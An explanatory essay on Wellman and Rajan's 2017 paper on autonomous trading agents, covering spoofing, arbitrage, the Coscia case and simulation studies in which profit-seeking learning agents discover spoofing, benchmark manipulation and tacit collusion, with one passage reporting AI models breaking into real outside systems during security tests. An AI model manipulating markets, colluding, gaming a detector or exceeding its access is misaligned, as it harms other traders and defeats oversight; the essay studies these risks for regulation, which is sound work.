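# Wellman and Rajan's "Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents" (2017)

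## The paper and the trading concepts it uses

"Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents" is a 2017 article in the journal *Minds and Machines* by the computer scientist Michael Wellman and the finance scholar Uday Rajan, both of the University of Michigan. An autonomous trading agent is software that decides what to buy and sell in a financial market and places the orders without a person approving each one. Wellman and Rajan argue that as these agents become more competent, they will take initiative over a wider range of actions, including some that their makers never chose, such as market manipulation, and that society will then need clearer ethical and legal boundaries for them, with norms and enforcement to support those boundaries. The article is conceptual and reports no new experiments.

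Wellman and Rajan treat finance both as a problem in its own right and as a test case for regulating autonomous agents in general. Finance is a reasonable test case because regulators already had trouble telling legitimate innovation from manipulation when the traders were human, as Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge point out in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, their introduction to the journal issue that carried the article. They also caution that Wellman and Rajan take the existing financial system for granted, and that anyone who wants to apply their conclusions to other fields would have to examine the underlying ethical framework.

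### Origin and authors

The work came out of a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on large-scale risks from technology. Kumar's profile for the institute, *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (2016), gives the project's title as "Understanding and Mitigating AI Threats to the Financial System" and the recommended amount as $200,000. Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project funded the grant programme. Most of the plan was technical. Wellman proposed to simulate markets full of software traders, search them for weaknesses, and use the results to design market rules and monitoring tools.

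Wellman and Rajan first presented the paper on 9 July 2016 in New York, at a one-day workshop just before IJCAI-16, a large international AI conference. The programme on the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* page lists it as a "Discussion Paper". Wellman was on the workshop's programme committee, and the Future of Life Institute provided additional funding for the event. The abstract in the University of Oxford's *Abstracts, Ethics for AI Workshop, IJCAI-16, New York* matches the 2017 journal abstract word for word, so the stated thesis did not change between the two versions. The journal issue grew out of the workshop, and three of the issue's four papers had been on the programme.

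Wellman built trading software and simulated markets. He had published a book, *Trading Agents* (2011), and in 2009 had proposed that exchanges match orders once a second instead of continuously, so that traders could not profit from being a few microseconds faster than everyone else. Rajan, a professor of business administration at Michigan and chair of its finance group, contributed the finance expertise. Their references reflect both backgrounds, covering option pricing and the economics of illegal price manipulation as well as machine ethics and superintelligence.

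### Orders, arbitrage and manipulation

Most of the article's examples depend on how an exchange handles orders. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price or better. For example, someone willing to pay at most $29.95 a share for 100 shares enters a limit order to buy 100 shares at $29.95. If nobody will sell at that price, the order waits, and the buyer can cancel it at any time before a seller accepts. The order book is the list of these waiting orders, and other traders can usually see it. If the highest buy order is at $29.95 and the lowest sell order is at $30.00, a newcomer can sell immediately at $29.95 or buy immediately at $30.00. The newcomer can also use the book to guess where the price is heading. Many sell orders just above the current price, for instance, suggest that the price is about to fall.

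Arbitrage means profiting from a price difference between equivalent assets by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. In Kumar's example, a stock trades at $30 in one market and $32 in another, so an agent that buys in the first and immediately sells in the second makes $2 a share. A stock can have two prices at once because it trades on several exchanges. According to *AI and Game Theory*, rule changes by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1998 and 2005 let electronic platforms compete with the main exchanges and allowed fast traders to profit from such price differences.

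The $2 figure is before costs. In *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, a June 2016 talk to AI safety researchers, Wellman (2016) listed the obstacles to profiting from a price gap: transaction costs, the cost of transporting or storing the asset, execution risk, and the difficulty of deciding what counts as the "same" asset. Execution risk is the chance that one side of the trade fails. Suppose fees are 10 cents a share, so a successful trade earns $1.90, but a rival sometimes takes the $32 bid first and the agent must sell at $29.50, losing 60 cents including fees. With these invented numbers, the agent breaks even if the second trade fails 76% of the time. If the gap were 20 cents and everything else stayed the same, it would break even at a failure rate of only about 14%, so beating rivals to the trade matters more when the gap is small.

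Arbitrage is legal, and it tends to pull the two prices together. Market manipulation is conduct that misleads other traders by artificially affecting prices. For example, a shareholder manipulates the market if he publishes a false report of a takeover bid and sells as the price rises. The SEC definition that Wellman quoted in the talk also requires the conduct to be intentional, which causes problems when the trader is a program. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Episode #22* (2017), a podcast interview, Wellman and Rajan also started with an agent built for arbitrage before moving on to spoofing and other manipulation. Wellman divides this progression into four levels of initiative, from passively searching for price gaps to subverting markets.

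Spoofing, the manipulation that comes up most often, means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone fills them, to give a false picture of supply or demand. Wellman illustrated it with data that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority had published on a trader named Michael Coscia. The episode lasts about 0.6 seconds. Quantities in the data are in lots, the market's standard contract size.

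| Milliseconds | What Coscia's orders did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Buy order for 17 lots at 115.86 |
| 23 to 231 | Sell orders for 122, 85 and 54 lots at 115.89, 115.88 and 115.87 |
| 232 to 234 | Other traders fill the buy order for 17 lots |
| 257 to 265 | All three sell orders cancelled |
| 294 | Sell order for 17 lots at 115.88 |
| 316 to 550 | Buy orders for 99, 88 and 122 lots at 115.82, 115.83 and 115.86 |
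| 579 | Another trader fills the sell order for 17 lots |
| 593 to 609 | All three buy orders cancelled |

Coscia wanted only the small orders to trade. In the first half, sell orders for 261 lots made it look as though many traders wanted to sell, and Coscia bought 17 lots from other traders at 115.86. In the second half, buy orders for 309 lots made it look as though many wanted to buy, and Coscia sold the 17 lots at 115.88. He gained 0.02 per unit and could repeat the method immediately. No single step in the table is unusual, since honest traders routinely cancel orders when prices move.

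### How a program could learn this

A programmer can write a spoofing strategy by hand, but in the 2016 talk Wellman asked whether a program could learn one. The obvious candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its actions to increase a numerical reward. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, the finance economist Goldstein (2026) describes a common version, Q-learning. The program keeps a table that scores each action in each state by its expected payoff. After each action, it moves the corresponding score part of the way towards the observed result.

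For example, a program's table might give a score of 2 to buying when sell orders outnumber buy orders. The program buys in that situation, and the trade earns 5. If new experience has a weight of 0.1, the updated score is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5, or 2.3. A full version of the calculation also counts the profit expected from later steps. Another setting determines how often the program tries something other than its current best action. This exploration usually tapers off as the scores become more reliable.

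If the program's possible actions include placing a large sell order and cancelling it a moment later, it will try this during exploration. If cheaper purchases tend to follow, the score for the sequence goes up and the program repeats it. Nobody has to instruct the program to mislead anyone, because its reward is profit, regardless of why the price fell. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) cites Wellman and Rajan for the worry that such agents could create new forms of market abuse, and its introduction attributes the danger to programs that optimise a reward with no awareness of regulation. Experiments are needed to determine whether learning programs find such strategies.

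### What sets trading algorithms apart

Human traders also look for loopholes, and some of them spoof. In the 2016 talk Wellman named three things that make algorithms different.

The first was speed and precision. Programs react far faster than people and can coordinate across many markets at once. Wellman gave the example of a New York trader who splits a large order among several exchanges. The first piece reaches an exchange in Weehawken, New Jersey. High-frequency trading firms (which use very fast computers and connections to trade in tiny fractions of a second) see it there and race to the New York Stock Exchange's machines in Mahwah and Nasdaq's in Carteret to get in ahead of the other pieces. The race takes about 200 microseconds. It is less clear whether this speed has produced a new kind of market behaviour. Wellman cited a 2013 study by Johnson and colleagues that counted 18,520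 ultrafast price extremes in five years and attributed them to algorithms interacting with each other, but also cited other researchers who blamed a special order type that bypasses the usual routing to the best available price.

Wellman's second feature was autonomy, meaning that an algorithm applies programmed and learned models to circumstances its makers may not have anticipated. The third was scalability. A firm can copy a method across securities and exchanges worldwide, whereas a human trader has to teach it to colleagues one at a time. Of the three, autonomy matters most to the ethical argument, because speed and copying would also multiply the effects of a strategy that a person had picked and checked.

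Knight Capital's failure, the best-known disaster in automated trading, is a poor guide to this worry. Knight was a US firm that made money by standing ready to buy and sell shares. On 1 August 2012 it launched new software. According to Kumar, the launch started testing software instead of the live trading program, and millions of bad orders went out while staff tried to stop it. Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes, nearly four times its profit for 2011. Later that month, Flanagan (2012) reported in *Raging Against the Algo Machines* that the faulty algorithm had almost bankrupted the firm.

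Knight's software malfunctioned, but Wellman and Rajan worry mainly about an agent that works as designed and, when told to make money, finds a harmful way to do it. Boddington and colleagues suggest that the large financial penalties of badly operating agents give people a strong incentive to deal with the problem. That seems right for malfunctions, since Knight bore its own loss and had a strong reason to prevent another. But an agent that has learned to spoof makes money for its owner at other traders' expense, so the owner has little financial reason to look into it until a regulator investigates.

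### How far AI agents trade alone in late 2026

How much trading is autonomous depends on the part of the market and on what "autonomous" means. Kumar put algorithms' share of US stock trading at over half in 2016, and Wellman and Rajan treated high-frequency trading as one type of autonomous trading. Such programs place orders without a person approving each one. Goldstein distinguishes conventional algorithms, which follow instructions from the people who deploy them, from newer ones that find their own strategies. Professional firms say they make little use of unsupervised AI of the newer kind.

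*AI in Trading*, published in February 2026 by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private-sector body that works on conduct standards for wholesale markets, concluded that fully autonomous AI trading systems are "not yet present in financial markets". This is the industry's description of itself, and the review did not cover generative AI (Lambert, 2026, *AI in Markets*). In October, a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority similarly found that AI use was widespread but autonomous trading and execution remained limited (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). The hedge fund Citadel has teams with AI agents that do independent research. But according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, it encourages its fundamental investment teams to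 use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings, not to form investment theses independently.

Small investors have gone further. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood (2026) let customers connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account, and warned that an agent may place orders without the customer's direct input on each one. In late September it offered ready-made agents, running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that more than 150,000 customers, about half of one percent, had already opened agent accounts with the earlier tool. But by default, agents need the customer's approval for each trade, according to Robinhood's product page *Put institutional power to work*, and a Robinhood executive told The Information in the summer that some customers seemed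 to use the accounts mainly for research.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Wellman called the specific methods of algorithmic trading "highly secretive" in 2016, and told Kumar that people outside the firms knew the firms could automate manipulation, but not how far they had done so. Ten years later, Goldstein reports that researchers still have no data on which market participants rely on which algorithms. The public order book shows that an order disappeared after 26 milliseconds, but not whether a person planned this or a program learned to do it.

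## How an arbitrage agent could move from finding price gaps to creating them

### The agent and how it finds gaps

Trading firms keep their methods secret, so Wellman reasoned from a generic agent that any competent firm could build. In the 2016 talk, he called it ARB-BOT. The simplest version monitors several markets for differences in the price of the same asset and trades when a difference exceeds its costs. It sends the buy and sell orders almost simultaneously, so prices have little time to change between them.

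The hard part is deciding what counts as the same asset. One company's shares on two exchanges are an easy case, but some assets are equivalent only in combination. Suppose a fund holds one share of company A and one share of company B. If A trades at $30, B at $20 and the fund at $50.40, the agent can sell the fund, buy both shares and collect 40 cents before costs. In the Philosophical Disquisitions interview, Wellman and Rajan discussed this kind of arbitrage on securities that track an index.

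Wellman proposed two ways to search for such relations. One is for an agent to reason from the descriptions of the securities. For example, the right to buy a share for $30 by a certain date can never be worth less than the right to buy it for $35 by the same date. If the $30 right costs $1.00 and the $35 right costs $1.20, the agent can buy the first, sell the second and keep the 20-cent difference, with no risk of losing money later whatever happens to the share price. Wellman and Rajan mention a related method in which contracts are written in formal logic and a theorem prover derives inequalities like this one. Market prices that violate an inequality reveal an arbitrage opportunity.

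A program could instead use machine learning. It might learn from past prices that the shares of two oil companies rarely drift more than $1 apart, and trade when the gap reaches $3. No contract guarantees that this gap will close, and it may not if one of the companies has just lost a lawsuit. Learned equivalence is therefore riskier, but it lets a program find relations that nobody has described. Market data can also show how prices respond to orders, including the agent's own. Contract descriptions don't include this information, so an agent that learns from data is better able to start moving prices.

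At the first of Wellman's four levels of initiative, the agent only searches for price gaps. Wellman suggested building public versions that search without trading, to give early warning of what private AI systems might be finding.

### Widening a gap by spoofing

At the second level, the agent moves prices to widen the gaps. Suppose a share trades at $30.00 in one market and $30.05 in another, and the two trades cost 10 cents in total, so the agent can't profit from the gap. But if it places large sell orders in the first market, other traders may expect a fall and accept $29.90. The agent buys at $29.90, sells at $30.05 before the price in the second market falls, and cancels the large orders, making 5 cents a share after costs. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) used robots in a laboratory market with human traders. The robots either detected price gaps between two equivalent shares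 or tried to create them.

Michael Coscia, whose trades Wellman used to illustrate this level, worked in a single market and exploited a gap between two moments. In about 0.6 seconds he bought 17 lots at 115.86 and sold them at 115.88, each time using large orders on the other side of the book to move the price. The contracts were Brent crude futures, which are agreements to trade oil at a set price on a later date, and the prices are in dollars per barrel. One lot is 1,000 barrels, according to ICE's *Brent Crude Futures*, the exchange's specification. His gross gain was therefore:

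17 lots × 1,000 barrels × ($115.88 − $115.86) = $340

The same figure appears in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2013), the decision in which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Coscia $903,176.

The second half of the sequence made a large difference. Just after Coscia cancelled his sell orders, the highest bid was $115.84. If he had sold all 17 lots at that price, he would have lost $340. Instead he asked for $115.88, two cents above the lowest asking price, and added large buy orders until somebody paid it.

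These orders were much larger than usual for Brent, where the average displayed order was for 2 lots. According to the FCA's *Animated example of Mr Coscia's trading*, Coscia's large sell orders made up 84% to 89% of all sell orders within five cents of the best price, and his large buy orders made up 64% to 87% on the buy side. Traders who used the order book to judge supply and demand were therefore mostly seeing his orders.

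He repeated the pattern hundreds of times on some days. Over six weeks in 2011 he made $279,920 on three oil contracts before transaction costs, although he lost $9,350 on one of them. The harm went beyond the traders he dealt with, since at least one significant firm left the exchange because of his trading.

Coscia designed the program himself, so his case shows that spoofing can be profitable, but not whether a program would discover it on its own. The program's hand-written rules are also good evidence that he did not want his large orders to trade. As soon as anyone filled even part of a large order, the program cancelled all the remaining large orders, but it had no such rule for the small ones. Only 0.1% of his large Brent orders traded in full, against 44.5% of the small ones. A program that had learned the same behaviour might contain only numerical scores, with no rule for an investigator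 to find.

### New instruments, split markets and false news

An agent at the third level creates gaps where none existed. Wellman listed two methods, new financial instruments and the deliberate fragmenting of markets.

If an agent could issue the two-share fund from the earlier example, it would create a new price and profit whenever buyers overpaid. Firms routinely launch funds and other instruments, and many customers want them. The motive is more doubtful if the designer makes an instrument complicated so that buyers will misjudge its value.

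Fragmenting means spreading the trade in one asset over more marketplaces. Going from two marketplaces to ten raises the number of price pairs to compare from one to 45. An agent might post attractive prices on a little-used exchange, draw some trading there, and then profit when prices on the two exchanges diverge. Wellman's own research suggests why this could be harmful. In *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking*, Wellman (2023) described traders who use tiny speed advantages to profit from trades that would have happened anyway. An agent that splits a market to do this adds a cost for investors and may give them nothing in return.

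Wellman's fourth level is the malicious subversion of markets. Kumar's examples are putting artificial items on the market to mislead traders and hacking accounts to report false events. Wellman and Rajan cite a real case that fits this level, although people carried it out, not a trading agent.

On 14 May 2015, a fictitious firm called PTG Capital Partners offered to buy the cosmetics company Avon for $18.75 a share, 181% above the market price, according to Fox Business' *SEC Sues Over Alleged Hoax Avon Buyout Bid*. The offer appeared in EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings, and Avon's shares rose 20%. Gandel (2015) reported in *Here's how much the Avon stock fraudster who infiltrated the SEC made* that whoever posed as PTG got an EDGAR login by filling out a form, giving a London mailing address and allegedly faking a notary's confirmation.

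The SEC (2015) accused a Bulgarian trader, Nedko Nedev, of selling almost half of an account's Avon position at the inflated prices, which earned him about $5,000 more than he would have received otherwise. He was still about $85,000 down on Avon overall. SEC (2020) announced in March of that year that a court had ordered him to pay a $470,000 penalty after he failed to contest the case. One false document had briefly moved a large company's share price by a fifth, and Gandel notes a joke at the time that the scheme could only have fooled computers.

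The ethical and legal boundary first becomes unclear at the second level. Searching for gaps is legal, and a fake takeover bid is fraud. Spoofing is also illegal, but honest traders place and cancel orders too, and the difference is the trader's intent. Boddington and colleagues ask what would count as intent in a machine. At the third level, the boundary can be unclear even when the intent is known. If a designer openly admits to launching an instrument to profit from other people's pricing mistakes, the launch may still be lawful, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it is wrong.

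### The premises behind the argument

The worry about spoofing rests on four premises:

1. The agent's reward is profit.
2. The agent may place orders and cancel them.
3. Other traders draw inferences from the order book.
4. The agent learns well enough to exploit those inferences.

If all four are true, an agent could discover spoofing and would have a reason to keep doing it. But not every such agent will necessarily spoof, because another strategy may be more profitable or somebody may notice. For instance, the exchange's monitoring tool picked out Coscia's pattern.

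If the designers subtract a penalty for manipulation from the agent's profit, spoofing may no longer increase the reward, and the agent would then have no reason to learn it. But the designers need to define manipulation in terms that a program can measure. A charge for every cancelled order, for example, would also penalize an agent that cancels because the price has moved. The problem can also arise with rewards other than profit, as long as the reward goes up when the agent gets better prices. An agent that buys shares for a pension fund and is rewarded for buying cheaply also does better if it can push the price down first.

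Spoofing is very dangerous for an agent that cannot cancel its orders. If other traders had bought all 261 lots that Coscia pretended to sell, he would have owed them 261,000 barrels. Each one-cent rise in the price would then have cost him $2,610 on those barrels, over seven times what he made from the sequence. A ban on quick cancellation would therefore remove most of the appeal of spoofing, but it would also burden honest traders. It would not stop manipulation through real trades, such as buying heavily to push up a price that another contract depends on.

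Other traders control only the premise about inference. If they all ignored the order book, fake orders would not change their behaviour. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman modelled some traders who ignore the book and others who use it to predict prices. But a whole market seems unlikely to choose to ignore the book, because it usually contains real information, and a trader who starts reading it while everyone else ignores it gains an advantage. Automation does not remove the weakness either. The FCA concluded that the traders most likely to be affected by Coscia were themselves using automated systems.

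An agent with too little learning ability would spoof only if a person programmed it to, as Coscia did, and it would be much clearer whom to blame. Spoofing is harder to learn than a simple trade because the reward comes late. Coscia's large orders earned nothing themselves, and he locked in the profit only when the small sell order traded at 579 milliseconds. A learning program has to connect that profit with orders it placed several steps earlier. Goldstein reports simulations in which learning algorithms manipulated prices for profit, which is experimental evidence that an agent could learn to do so.

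The argument reaches the higher levels only with a broader second premise. Wellman told the Senate that AI has succeeded in trading partly because its connection to markets is so simple, just streams of buy and sell orders. A program that can send only those messages cannot file a fake takeover bid, however well it learns. An agent with a web browser and an email account could have filled out PTG's form, so how far up the levels an agent can go depends on what its owner connects it to as well as how capable it is. In the same testimony, Wellman warned that language models open new channels because they can question people for information and feed them misleading information.

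### Finance as a case study for other agents

Wellman generalised from finance partly because, as he told Kumar, experience with near-term AI is one way to prepare for much more advanced systems. He hoped lessons from regulating today's agents would still be useful "when the superintelligence comes along". Finance offers unusually long experience with autonomous agents, and Wellman considers algorithmic trading their first widespread use in a high-stakes part of the economy.

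Boddington and colleagues, the editors of the journal issue, object that the paper takes the existing financial order for granted, and they argue that this matters more once machines are involved. People think and act slowly, which limits any system they run. Fast programs operating at massive scale remove that limit, and the strain may expose questions about the system's basic values that everyone could previously ignore. The objection is strongest at the third level, because no one can judge a new instrument or a split market without some view of what markets are for. It is weaker against the paper's treatment of spoofing and false filings, because few ethical views would permit lying to people for money, whatever their position on finance.

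In *Reframing AI Discourse*, from the same issue, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) raise a problem with the word "autonomous". They argue that it leads people to credit machines with something like human autonomy and encourages "sociotechnical blindness", a failure to see the essential part humans play at every stage of designing and deploying an AI system. They prefer to describe AI research as the design of artefacts that can achieve a goal without a programmer specifying every step.

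This correction is useful for the arbitrage agent. People choose profit as the reward, decide which orders the agent may send and open its trading account, and saying "the agent decided to spoof" leaves them out. But Wellman and Rajan's argument still holds without that wording, because it depends only on nobody having fully specified the agent's course of action, which Johnson and Verdicchio's own description allows. Johnson and Verdicchio's point makes it harder for a firm to disown what its agent did, but it does not settle which of the people involved should have foreseen the spoofing.

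A recent case outside finance shows both sides of this. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. People had left them connected by mistake and had run them without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, but the models carried out the break-ins themselves.

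Much of the argument carries over to other agents. A program that sells goods online might have a reward for sales, permission to post text, and customers who trust reviews. If it learned well enough, it could discover that fake reviews raise sales. Each of the four premises has a counterpart here, and someone who wanted to prevent the fake reviews could look for the one that is easiest to make false.

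Markets make both learning and policing easier than most other settings do. A trading agent gets a precise numerical result within seconds and can try again thousands of times a day. Exchanges also keep a record of every order, accurate enough for the FCA to reconstruct Coscia's trades to the millisecond, and specialised regulators can demand to see it. An agent that negotiates contracts or advises patients gets slower and vaguer feedback, and often nobody keeps a comparable record. So if regulators cannot control learned manipulation in finance, even with such good evidence, they will probably struggle in other fields too. Success in finance would be weaker evidence that the same methods will work elsewhere.

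## Experiments on whether trading agents learn to manipulate

Coscia's hand-written program made money by spoofing. Researchers have since used simulated markets to test how much manipulation pays and whether an agent told only to seek profit discovers it.

In early experiments, researchers often programmed the manipulation into the trading agents. According to *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues (2016) used reinforcement learning but supplied spoofing as a ready-made action, so the program only had to learn when to use it.

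### A market with and without a spoofer

In 2017 Wang and Wellman simulated a market for one security with either 28 or 65 ordinary traders. Some set prices only from their own estimates of the security's value. Others also used the order book to estimate the chance that a bid at a given price would succeed, counting unfilled bids at that price or higher as failures.

Suppose such a trader is considering a bid of $99 and remembers four orders that count as successes and four that count as failures. The trader estimates the chance that the bid will be filled as 4/(4 + 4), or 50%. If a spoofer adds four more unfilled bids, the estimate drops to 4/(4 + 8), or 33%, and the trader will probably bid higher.

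The spoofer in the model kept a fake buy order for 200 units just below the highest bid. Everyone else traded one unit at a time, and the order book in the smaller market normally held about 12 units on each side. Wang and Wellman ran 20,000 pairs of simulations for each setting, and the two simulations in each pair were identical except that only one included the spoofer. Prices rose in every market that contained traders who learned from the order book, and they rose more in the smaller markets.

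Wang and Wellman, with two co-authors, published a fuller version of the study in 2021 that gives the effect on each group. In the 28-trader markets, traders who learned from the book together lost 184 of the model's price units on average, and those who ignored it gained 19. In the 65-trader markets, the first group lost 238 and the second gained 40. The combined loss was less than 1% of the total possible gains from trade.

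The spoofer's own gain was also modest. Wang and Wellman had an agent buy one unit cheaply, wait, and sell it, with or without spoofing in between. In the smaller markets it made 206.1 on average with spoofing and 201.8 without. In the larger ones it made 50.5 with spoofing and 46.3 without. The gain was small partly because the agent had only one unit to sell, whereas Coscia sold 17 lots at a time.

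When Wang and Wellman let the traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, fewer of them used the order book, but in most markets some still did. The spoofer followed a fixed script, so the experiment did not test whether an agent would discover spoofing on its own. The model also assumed that the spoofer could always cancel its fake order before anyone filled it.

### Learning to move a benchmark

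Wellman's group came closer to testing whether agents discover manipulation when it studied a different kind, the manipulation of financial benchmarks. A benchmark is a published figure used to set the payouts of many contracts. It is computed from market prices or, in some older cases, from banks' own reports. After banks were caught manipulating LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark based on such reports, reformers wanted benchmarks based on actual trades. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) examined whether a trader could move a trade-based benchmark too.

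Their market had ten ordinary traders and one agent with a stake in the benchmark. The benchmark was the volume-weighted average price, which is the total money paid in all trades divided by the total number of shares traded. The agent's payoff was:

trading gains + outside holdings × benchmark

The holdings were either 40 or −40 units, so the agent gained from a higher benchmark in some runs and a lower one in others. In 2019 the manipulator was hand-written. It calculated an ordinary price for each order, then shifted it by a fixed amount in the direction that favored its holdings.

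In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) added strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network in place of a table of scores. The manipulator again had outside holdings tied to the benchmark. Manipulation lowered its gains from trading but significantly raised its gains from the benchmark.

An invented example shows why deliberate losses can pay. Suppose other traders exchange 90 shares at $100, which is what the shares are worth. The agent buys another 10 at $102 and so loses $20. The benchmark becomes:

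(90 × $100 + 10 × $102) / 100 = $100.20

If the agent holds a contract that pays the benchmark price on 200 shares, the extra 20 cents is worth $40, and the agent gains $20 overall. With a contract on 100 shares it would break even, and with a smaller one it would lose money. In this example, manipulation is profitable only if the contract covers more shares than the whole market trades while the benchmark is being set, which is why thinly traded markets make risky benchmarks.

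The ordinary traders in the simulation gained from the manipulation, because the agent was in effect subsidising their trades. The people on the other side of the benchmark contracts lost money, and they might never trade in the manipulated market.

The manipulation depended on the designers' decision to include the agent's holdings in its payoff. In the example above, an agent with no contract would lose $20, and training would steer it away from such trades. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect benchmark manipulation from an agent whose reward covers only its own trades. But the incentive is realistic. Banks and funds do hold contracts tied to benchmarks, and a firm that rewards its agent for the firm's overall profit automatically includes those contracts. Nobody has to tell the agent what they are for.

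### An agent that discovered spoofing, and two attempts to stop it

A trader does not need outside holdings to spoof. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, trained an agent whose reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. The simulated market contained 1,000 traders that did not use the order book and 10 fast traders that predicted prices from it.

The agent could buy at once, offer to buy slightly below the current price, sell, cancel its orders, refresh an offer, or do nothing. It also received a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held stock and whether it had unfilled orders. None of the six actions is improper on its own. Byrd had first used hand-written strategies to check that both honest trading and spoofing could make money with these actions.

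Byrd trained a separate neural network to recognise spoofing, using sequences of 20 orders and cancellations, some of them from a hand-written spoofer. This detector gives a score from 0 to 1, and it made 37 mistakes on about 522,000 sequences it had not seen before.

| Agent | Average daily profit | Detector score | Result for order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, honest | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
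| Hand-written, spoofing | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learning, could only buy at once, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Learning, all six actions | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learning, suspicious profits reduced | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Learning, suspicious actions made less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

Given all six actions, the agent learned to spoof without encouragement. With somewhat smaller fake orders, it made about $121,000 a day, more than either of Byrd's hand-written spoofers. It also had rare but very large losses, probably on days when somebody filled the fake orders.

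Byrd tried two remedies, both using the detector during training. The first changed the reward by multiplying the profit on a trade by one minus the detector's score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 counted as $100. The second left the reward unchanged. Before each move, the program calculated how suspicious its recent history would look with each possible action added, and made the suspicious actions less likely. Each agent kept roughly a third of the unrestricted agent's profit, and its detector scores fell by about 90% or more. The rare large losses also disappeared.

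Byrd concluded that these agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but the table leaves some room for doubt. The agents earned about 50 times as much as the one that could not cancel orders, and the order-book traders still lost more than $80,000 a day, either to these agents or because of them. The agents may have found a legitimate use for the extra actions, or a kind of spoofing that the detector missed, since it had learned from variations on a single hand-written strategy. Byrd defines spoofing in the experiment as a high detector score and acknowledges that the method can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises.

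A firm could avoid this problem by taking away the agent's ability to leave orders waiting and cancel them. In Byrd's market, that eliminated the spoofing but also nearly all the profit.

### When a market maker's best strategy includes spoofing

Market makers are firms that earn money by continually offering both to buy and to sell, so they can't give up waiting orders. In November 2023 Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, worked out when a market-making algorithm would learn to spoof. They gave it ordinary orders of different sizes, but no spoofing action, and rewarded it for profit minus a penalty for holding a large inventory. They count it as spoofing when the algorithm places a large order on one side of the book and then an order on the other side.

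The strategy depends on the imbalance of the book:

(volume at best bid − volume at best ask) / (volume at best bid + volume at best ask)

Cartea and colleagues call the book "buy-heavy" when the imbalance is above 1/3. If there are 300 shares on each side, the imbalance is zero. Adding a fake bid for 600 shares raises it to (900 − 300)/(900 + 300), or 0.5.

Their Nasdaq data from April 2023 suggest how much such a shift could be worth. For Apple, orders to buy immediately arrived 0.176 times a second when the book was neutral and 0.525 times a second when it was buy-heavy. These orders were smaller when the book was buy-heavy, so shares bought per second rose by only about two-thirds, from roughly 20 to 33. A market maker who wants to sell would therefore find buyers sooner in a buy-heavy book.

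For every stock they examined, Cartea and colleagues found some range of inventory penalties for which the best strategy includes spoofing. The more inventory the market maker tolerates, the more often the algorithm spoofs, because it can accept an occasional unwanted fill. Spoofing becomes less attractive as the gap between the best bid and best ask narrows, and it disappears in the model if the gap is zero.

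The algorithm sometimes even benefits when somebody fills the large order, because the tilted book helps it resell quickly. This does not fit the usual definition of spoofing, which requires an intent to cancel.

The result is broader than Byrd's in one respect, since it applies to any algorithm that finds the best strategy in the model, not just one training method. But it relies on the assumption that other traders react to a fake imbalance as they do to a real one. The Nasdaq figures record how traders behaved when the book was lopsided for any reason, and some of those imbalances probably reflected real news that would have brought in buyers anyway. Cartea and colleagues did relax another assumption, that a large order always tilts the book, and their conditions still held as long as the order made a tilt meaningfully more likely.

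### What work since 2025 has added

By the end of 2023, researchers had good evidence that a fairly simple learner could discover how to spoof in a simulated market. Newer studies have looked at learning from limited data, several agents together, and manipulation through language.

In the July 2026 study *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, an agent could buy or sell up to 15 units at each of 21 steps and had to finish with no holdings. Its reward was the cash it made. In this market, a trade ten times as large moved the price only about 1.26 times as much (10 to the power 0.1). A trader can exploit this by varying the size and timing of trades so that buying pushes the price up more than selling brings it down. The agent found profitable round trips of this kind without knowing the formula for how trades move the price.

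The experiment compared the learning agent with a conventional method that started with the correct formula and only had to estimate the numbers in it from the same amount of data. The learning agent did better when prices were moderately noisy. The conventional method did better when there was little noise, and neither could find a profitable manipulation when there was a lot. So a firm's agent could discover manipulation by accident even if the firm has no accurate model of the market, but may fail to find a profitable manipulation if the market is volatile enough.

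Goldstein describes two 2025 working papers with Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which several agents learn side by side. In one, the agents receive information about an asset's changing value and a reward for their own trading profit. They cannot communicate. If they all trade aggressively on the information, they reduce each other's profits. The agents often learned to trade less aggressively, which earned them more than competition would have.

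The agents came to collude in two ways. When the market had little noise, they learned that trading aggressively would move the price past a threshold and trigger aggressive trading by the others. When it had a lot, a few bad experiences made them permanently avoid aggressive strategies, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At intermediate noise levels they did not collude. This collusion isn't manipulation in the usual sense, since nobody is misled, but it still made prices less informative and the market less liquid.

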